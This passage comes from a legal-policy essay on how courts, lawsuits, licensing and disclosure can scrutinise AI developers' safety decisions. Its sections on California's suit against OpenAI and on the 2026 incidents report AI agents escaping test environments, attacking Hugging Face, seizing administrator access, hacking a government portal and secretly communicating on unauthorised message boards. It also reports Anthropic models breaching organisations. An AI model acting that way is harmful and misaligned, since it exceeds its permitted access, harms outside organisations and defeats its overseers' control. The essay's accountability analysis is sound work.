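The claimant would also struggle to show that the government compelled the developer's decision. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing-home patients objected to being transferred to cheaper care. The state regulated their care and paid for most of it, but the Court held that the homes' staff had made the transfer decisions, and that a state does not become responsible for a private decision merely by approving it. A model's release therefore does not become a government act because a federal tester examined the model and raised no objection.

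A stronger case nearly arose in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its model Claude without usage restrictions. The threat appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Joint action would require officials to share in the decision that the claimant is challenging. Officials who help a developer choose which companies get early access to a model may come close to joint action. If they kept a security firm off the list for criticising the president, the firm could argue that they and the developer had together punished its speech. Someone who thought the model too dangerous to release to anyone would need evidence that officials had shared in the decision to release it.

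Even if the claimant won that argument, she would not get the kind of review the car-safety agency faced in *State Farm*. She could enforce only constitutional rights, and carelessness rarely violates those. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the jail stairs. The Supreme Court held that such negligence does not deprive anyone of liberty under the Constitution. A developer that overlooked a hole in its test environment could raise the same defense.

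### The English test

English courts have been willing to consider what a private body does as well as where its power comes from. In 1986, Datafin, a company bidding for a printing firm, complained to the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers that a rival had broken the takeover code. The Panel rejected the complaint. It wrote and enforced the code for the whole financial market, although at the time it had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it governed.

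The Court of Appeal held in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987) that judges could review the Panel's decisions, though it found nothing wrong with the decision challenged in that case. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, stressed that the Panel had enormous practical power, that the government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating, and that public regulators backed up its rulings. He excluded from review bodies whose power comes only from the consent of the people they govern.

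Later judges limited the decision's reach. The Jockey Club disqualified the Aga Khan's filly from the 1989 Oaks, which she had won, after a drug test found a banned substance. The Court of Appeal accepted that the club controlled a national industry but refused to review the disqualification, because the Aga Khan had agreed to the club's rules and the government had not made the club part of any system of public regulation. In other cases, judges have asked whether the government would have had to step in if the private body had not existed.

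Under these cases, a claimant would have one good argument against a developer, that bystanders never agreed to its decisions. She could add that governments are starting to regulate the same risks, so the state would act if developers did not. But OpenAI judges its own product, whereas the Panel judged other companies' conduct on behalf of a whole market. OpenAI's power to release a model comes from owning it, as with any other company's product. An English court would be more likely to review an industry body that set release standards for every developer, if ministers relied on it as a substitute for legislation.

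### When the government approves or delays a release

In the summer of 2026, the American government began to influence model releases directly, which gave claimants a public body to sue. President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the controls followed evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. They barred foreign nationals from using the models, potentially including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company cut off access for everyone.

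At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials had reportedly cleared a general release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank leans left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

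A court would consider each step separately, and a regime that nobody formally created is hard to challenge as a whole.

| Government step | Did it bind the developer? | Main obstacle to ordinary judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Yes | Congress exempted most export-control decisions from it |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | No, OpenAI agreed | There was no order to set aside |
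| Clearance for general release of GPT-5.6 | No law required it | Cancelling it would not have stopped the release |
| Unpublished "voluntary" framework | Apparently not | It may have no legal consequences |

The export controls had the clearest legal effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from judicial review under the APA. If Commerce relied on that law, Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but probably not an ordinary claim that the decision was arbitrary.

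The framework, dated 31 July, meets one half of the finality test because officials have finished it. It must also have legal consequences, and a developer that declines to take part apparently breaks no law. A claimant could answer that the scheme may not be voluntary in practice, and courts treat finality as a practical question. In a lawsuit Anthropic filed in March over a different dispute, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that even a social-media post by Hegseth was final. He had told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce this by quietly refusing them future contracts. But Lin found no final action by five agencies that had only taken steps to comply with a similar order from the president.

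The framework seems more voluntary than Hegseth's command did. A developer would have a much better case if officials punished it for refusing to take part. The June export controls are weak evidence of such punishment, since they responded to a reported flaw in one company's model and came seven weeks before officials finished the framework. The framework's text might help, but Bot Mutiny reported in November that the government was still withholding every page of it.

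Developers have another way to challenge informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors to stop selling books it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the commission could not ban anything. If a court accepted that releasing a model is speech, a developer could argue that a threatening government request was also censorship.

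None of this helps someone who thinks the government was too lenient. Suppose a hospital had believed GPT-5.6 would expose it to cyberattacks and had sued over the July clearance. OpenAI did not legally need permission, so it could have released the model even if a judge had cancelled the clearance. The hospital would have lacked standing because the court could not have remedied its problem.

It would also have had to show a real risk to itself. A federal appeal court accepted a small risk as sufficient in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), where an environmental group challenged exemptions for an ozone-depleting pesticide. Experts put the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about one in 200,000, which meant two to four expected cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many people one AI model's release will hurt.

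### Anthropic's lawsuits over its supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much more a developer can do when the government acts against it. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work. The Pentagon issued designations under two statutes in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

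In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which an official had prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin found that the statute covered the risk that an adversary would sabotage a system, not a supplier's open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon's rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had done it instead.

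The reasons also kept changing. Michael told the court in mid-March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but he left that claim out of a second statement a week later. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, he had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that the stated reasons were a pretext. She cancelled the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures.

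The federal appeal court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation of Anthropic, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would fail when needed, because Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude and it had already declined some tasks that government users requested. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company openly limiting its product.

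The difference comes partly from the statutes. The statute in the Washington case refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and the majority read it to cover a supplier's control over its product whatever the supplier's motive. The judges also treated procedural mistakes differently. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority excused them because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume the same about the other designation.

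*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation remains in force, so contractors risk breaking their obligations if they use Claude in defence work.

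Anthropic was able to go to court ten days after Hegseth's announcement because it could point to lost contracts. If it had given in instead, an American who sued because she feared surveillance by Claude would probably have lacked standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists who thought the government was likely to intercept their calls lacked standing because they could not show that it would. In the Anthropic litigation, outsiders could only file supporting briefs.

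But the lawsuit did reveal some of Anthropic's safety reasoning. The government publicly filed its record, which included three months of emails between Michael and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In them, Amodei explained why the company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. When a court reviews a government action against a developer, the developer's arguments to the government can become part of the decision record, but its internal discussions do not have to.

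### What a statute could create

A legislature could make release decisions reviewable by requiring a licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a system in which a developer would have to show a regulator that a model is safe before training or releasing it. The developer's test results and safety case would go into the regulator's file, and the regulator would have to explain its decision. If the regulator approved a model without considering a known way the model could escape, a judge could send the decision back. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law for this, because courts expect clear authorisation before an agency takes on such an important question.

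It is harder to say who could challenge a licence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask for a hearing and later go to court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor qualify. There is no equivalent radius for a model that people can use from anywhere. Congress can relax some standing requirements, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court held that it cannot let people sue in federal court without a concrete injury of their own. Hugging Face has already suffered one attack, so it might be able to challenge a licence for a similar test.

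State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing. California's judges sometimes let a person with no special stake sue to make officials perform a public duty. Many more people might therefore be able to challenge a licence issued by California than a federal one.

Licensing also has constitutional limits, which mostly protect the developer. Under the First Amendment, courts are suspicious of any rule that requires people to get permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the board decided quickly and went to court itself to stop a film, and the exhibitor could get a prompt court ruling. The Court has since relaxed some of these requirements for licences that don't depend on what the applicant wants to say.

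Nobody knows how far these cases apply to AI models. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it never became binding. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing law with proper safeguards could be upheld either way. Due process might also entitle a developer to notice and a hearing, depending on whether the law gives it a right to a licence once it meets the conditions.

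A licensing law would thus have to give developers quick access to the courts, while the public would get access only if the legislature chose to provide it, which current proposals don't always do. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review of any attempt to restrict a model, but doesn't propose the same for decisions to allow one. Anthropic responded to the export controls by calling for a fair and transparent statutory process, including for blocking unsafe releases.

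Another option is for the government to authorise private bodies that assess developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose to be certified by one of several competing bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. California's SB 813 started in 2025 as a bill of this type. The attorney general would have designated the certifiers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims.

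California adopted two laws on auditors' independence, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. If a state agency refuses to recognise an auditor or removes one from its list, a court can review that decision because a public body made it. That reason does not apply to an auditor's conclusion that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

An English case suggests how courts might treat an auditor's conclusion. Barclays had mis-sold financial products to small businesses and, under an agreement with the regulator, hired the accountants KPMG to check that its compensation offers were fair. Holmcroft Properties, unhappy with its offer, asked for judicial review of KPMG's approval. In 2018, the Court of Appeal refused, even though the regulator had approved KPMG's appointment and the bank could not make an offer without KPMG's agreement. A legislature that wanted judicial oversight could let people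 appeal an auditor's findings to a state agency, whose ruling a court could then review.

### Review bodies that companies set up themselves

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has created something close to a private court. Its Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision to remove or keep a post, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. According to its first annual report, it received more than a million appeals in 2021 and issued 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's decision.

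The Board publishes its reasons, and Meta has promised to follow its ruling on the post in question unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes in policy, which Meta must answer but may reject. In 2021, it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but found no basis in the company's rules for making it indefinite. It gave Facebook six months to decide on a proper penalty, much as a judge remands a decision to an agency, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board depends heavily on the company for evidence, and Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions in the case and answered two others only in part.

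By late 2025, Meta's Oversight Board counted about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations as implemented or in progress. For some of these, it relied on Meta's own account, without published proof. We can also learn little from this rate about the decisions Meta makes on its own. In January 2025, the company loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily and not saying whether it had studied the effects on human rights.

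A similar board for AI releases would have to work faster, because a developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas Meta can restore a post after months. The board would also need appellants who know what the company is about to do, and few users would know. Employees who disagreed with a release might be better placed to appeal, if the company let them do so before the release.

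In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose a different arrangement, pledging to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators could examine a decision while staff are still making it and notice technical flaws that a judge would miss. Judges usually can check only an agency's reasons and procedure. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that these checks can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.

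Embedded evaluators have the expertise, but they depend on the company for access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept limits on which days and questions they could cover, whereas an agency can't choose which of its decisions a claimant will challenge. A developer can also release a model over its evaluators' objections, unless it has given up the final say by contract. Outsiders would learn of the disagreement only if the evaluators were free to publish it.

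## How ordinary lawsuits examine developers' safety decisions

A developer has much less control over what outsiders see in a lawsuit than in an evaluation it invites. The plaintiff has to allege a recognised legal wrong, such as fraud, but can then demand the emails, logs and memos behind a safety decision.

### How lawyers obtain internal documents

Discovery lets each side demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. The material must be relevant to the dispute, and American federal courts also consider whether it is worth the effort and expense of producing. A judge can order a reluctant company to comply, and can fine it or treat disputed facts as proven if it still refuses. In late 2025, for example, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case, despite the company's objection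 that this would invade its users' privacy.

A private company in discovery lacks one protection that an agency has under FOI law, the deliberative process privilege, which only governments can claim. OpenAI would therefore normally have to produce a relevant memo warning that a test was unsafe. Lawyers could also question the staff who decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, even if nobody had written down why. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and a judge can punish it for losing them.

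State attorneys general can use an investigative subpoena to demand documents or testimony before they sue. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it isn't. The demand must still be reasonably specific and relevant to something the agency has authority to investigate. If a company refuses, officials need a court order to enforce the subpoena, which can delay the investigation.

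### What stays secret afterwards

The public never sees most of what lawyers obtain. Early in a case, the two sides usually agree on a protective order, which the judge signs. Each side can then mark documents as confidential, and the other may use them only for the lawsuit. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such an order could stop a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in a case against it.

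Documents become easier for the public to see once a party files them to support an argument, because courts presume that the public may read what judges rely on. In California, a company that wants to seal a filed document must show an interest that overrides public access and a substantial probability that disclosure would harm that interest. The judge must then seal no more than necessary. Details of an unpatched security flaw could meet this test, but documents that are merely embarrassing shouldn't. The test doesn't apply to documents filed only in discovery disputes, though, and lawyers never file most of the documents they receive.

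Lawyer-client privilege keeps some documents out of discovery. It protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who warned a company lawyer about a weak test environment would still have to testify about the weakness. After an accident, a company may ask its lawyers to commission the investigation, then claim that the report is privileged. Capital One tried this after a data breach in 2019, but a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

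A settlement usually ends discovery, and the protective order then typically requires each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents. A state can instead bargain for public disclosure, as Minnesota did in its 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry, which required cigarette makers to open millions of pages of internal files to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a public hazard.

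### What California alleges

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the July attack and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of the month. A press release from his office described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would provide information about the incident and its response. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

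The case, *People v. OpenAI*, is in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could exploit. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its security could not contain the models.

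Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. It also complains that OpenAI has given it almost no internal documents, so its evidence about the company's culture must come mostly from public material or from insiders who have approached it privately. Evidence obtained through discovery could support or undermine the allegation.

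According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number means little without a definition of "lost control", which could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face.

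The complaint describes a few of the other incidents, alleging that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and attacked databases of widely used code. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that an agent also hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. If so, this happened before the Hugging Face attack, which would help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable. That argument also depends on when OpenAI found out. The state itself writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

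Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about every incident the company knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that it instead received public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. On this account, the state has not received the internal messages that would show how staff made their decisions.

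OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports that the company says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts of the investigation could be true, since a company can give many briefings without handing over the documents officials need to check what it told them.

### The two legal claims

California's first claim relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by describing its monitoring and test environments as secure. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statements. The law also lets the state sue over conduct that another law forbids, such as unauthorised access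 to someone's computer. The state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with the safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge would therefore have to decide whether the risk was worth taking, which is closer to the merits of the decision than judicial review normally gets. In *State Farm*, for example, the justices asked whether the car-safety agency had explained its decision.

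Companies complain that nuisance law is too vague to regulate an industry, and some courts agree. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive, and in 2017 a state appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. OpenAI's tests may fit the traditional idea of a nuisance better than opioids or lead paint do, because the state is objecting to an activity that allegedly harmed outsiders while it was going on.

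The state wants an injunction, or court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return any money it acquired through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. The state may instead try to count misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of individual deceptive communications.

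In a statement to the Associated Press, Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison with other laboratories raises a reasonable question about fairness, but it may not help OpenAI in court. If developers knew about the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

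No court has ruled on the allegations. The latest development reported in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* is Bonta's defence of the lawsuit in his newsletter on 22 November. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened, but Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

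### Other people who have sued

Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI injured him, because he sues on behalf of the public. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. According to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case about a health insurer, so the groups might be allowed to sue. They would still have to justify the order they want.

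In a separate suit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another non-profit, accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group relies on a new statute barring defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if OpenAI cannot use that defence, the group must prove that the company acted "knowingly", so what staff knew about the agents in June and July would be central evidence.

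Florida has asked for the most direct control over a developer's future decisions. It sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October over harm to users. They want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to enforce that order because researchers don't agree on how to test for alignment.

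### When shareholders sue the directors

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring serious legal and safety risks, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government rules and that managers had briefed the board on general operations. The court found this insufficient because nobody had made sure the board heard about the central risk of selling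 food.

A lower Delaware court reached a similar decision about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors allegedly treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. In both cases, the judges decided only whether the claims could go ahead, so they took the shareholders' allegations as true. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million.

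Shareholder claims that directors failed to oversee safety usually fail, because shareholders have to show bad faith and not just poor judgment. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which makes it harder to argue that its board had no oversight system, so a shareholder would need evidence that directors knew of serious warnings and did nothing. Delaware's judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks, and the food and aviation companies whose shareholders have gotten past a motion to dismiss were heavily regulated. Laws like SB 53 may therefore strengthen a claim against an AI developer's board by placing specific legal duties on the company, which its directors would have to monitor.

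Shareholders often gather evidence by inspecting the company's records before they sue. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents this way. In March 2025, Delaware limited this right mainly to formal records, such as minutes, materials given to directors, and annual financial statements. Shareholders can get other records only in limited circumstances, for example if they show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. They could normally inspect a report to the board about the July attack, but probably not the messages in which on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue, unless somebody had forwarded those messages to the board.

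### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024, he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in California in spring 2026.

The lawsuit exposed disagreements that OpenAI would have had little reason to publish. Emails from 2017 showed that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had worried that Musk could gain absolute control over a future superhuman AI. In testimony that became public in November 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written before the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He admitted that in writing it he had relied heavily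 on what another executive told him. Discovery can therefore reveal dissent that its writer tried to leave no record of, and questioning under oath can reveal weaknesses in the evidence behind it.

This evidence was more about who could be trusted with power at OpenAI than about how the company had tested a particular model. Musk's claims also concerned promises to a charity, so no verdict on them could settle whether a release was safe. Even so, a coalition of more than 50 organisations argued in May that the trial was revealing governance failures, and asked Bonta to revisit the deal under which he had allowed OpenAI to restructure (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

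### How these cases differ from judicial review

| | Judicial review of an agency | *People v. OpenAI* | Delaware monitoring suit | *Musk v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Someone the decision injures (in England, anyone with a sufficient interest) | The attorney general, for the public | Shareholders, for the company | A donor who claims the charity broke its promises |
| What the court is asked | Was the decision lawful and properly reasoned? | Did OpenAI mislead or endanger the public? | Did directors fail to monitor a central risk? | Did OpenAI betray its charitable mission? |
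| Standard | Mostly whether the agency's reasons hold up | Unfair competition and nuisance law | Bad faith | Mainly the law of charitable trusts |
| Record | What the agency had before it | Whatever discovery produces | Board papers, then discovery | Emails, memos and testimony |
| Timing | Usually soon after a final decision | Four months after the attack | Usually after a disaster | Years after the promises |
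| Main remedy | Cancel the decision or send it back | Injunction and payments | Damages to the company | Return of gains, changes to the company |

The *Chenery* rule doesn't bind companies, so OpenAI's lawyers can offer better justifications than its staff had in July. But their opponents can use discovery to find out what the staff really thought, whereas someone challenging an agency usually has to accept the record the agency compiled.

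The legal claim also limits what the parties can examine. If OpenAI's staff had taken the same risk in July and the models had stayed contained, Hugging Face would have had no injury to sue over. California could still have challenged misleading statements about safety, but it would have had much less reason to investigate. Lawyers may therefore never request the records of a near miss, even though a near miss can reveal as much about a company's judgment as an accident does.

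## What developers' internal records would show

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' safety decisions comes from documents the developers chose to publish. Since 2023, a group of university researchers has measured how much information those documents contain.

### What is already public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main AI model, such as whether the company had published the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted their own answers, and the researchers searched public sources for the other six. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

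The average score was just under 41 out of 100. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what people did with the models after release. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help to sell a model, while evidence of risk could help somebody sue.

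The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria had changed, and only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers also added some low-scoring companies, such as xAI, which got 14. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 edition came out shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, and it was still in the news in October 2026, in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

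We would learn little about how a company makes safety decisions even from a perfect score. The researchers checked whether each company had published risk thresholds (seven had) and whether it had a body that reviewed its models before deployment. None of the 100 questions covers why the company released the model or whether anyone objected.

According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Outsiders can find such changes by comparing old and new policies, but they can't read the companies' internal discussions about them.

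### How the 2026 incidents became public

| What happened | When | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training | May | OpenAI, on 5 August | More than two months |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Three days, then eight |
| OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI, on 5 August | 17 days |
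| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |

OpenAI did not know that its models had attacked Hugging Face when Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

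OpenAI then went public quickly, within about a day of finding the evidence. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so we can't tell from this episode whether OpenAI would have disclosed an intrusion that no victim had noticed.

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the incidents to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's case prompted the other companies to search their records or to publish what they already knew, and their internal records would show which.

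OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California, but the public still has details of only a few, such as the June break-in at the Australian health-statistics portal.

### What the August reports explained

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a separate 91-page investigation the same day.

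OpenAI's report showed that its staff had seen warning signs earlier than was publicly known. Axios reports that about a month before the 27 June security alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Staff responding to that alert found the same board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. By OpenAI's account, the agents used the board so heavily that they destabilised a shared system on 4 July. Staff rebuilt the system and resumed the cyber evaluations, and the attack began within days.

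OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. To judge the decisions fairly, though, an outsider would need to know what staff believed when they made them. The outsider would also need to know whether the team that saw the board in May told anyone responsible for security, whether the on-call staff knew about that team's findings, and who approved the restart in July and what that person had heard.

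If the on-call staff had never heard about what happened in May, OpenAI had a communication problem. If they knew and thought the board was harmless, they misjudged the risk. If they thought it was dangerous but felt unable to interrupt an important test, the problem was pressure from their superiors. Unlike a timeline of events, chat messages and incident tickets could help distinguish these explanations.

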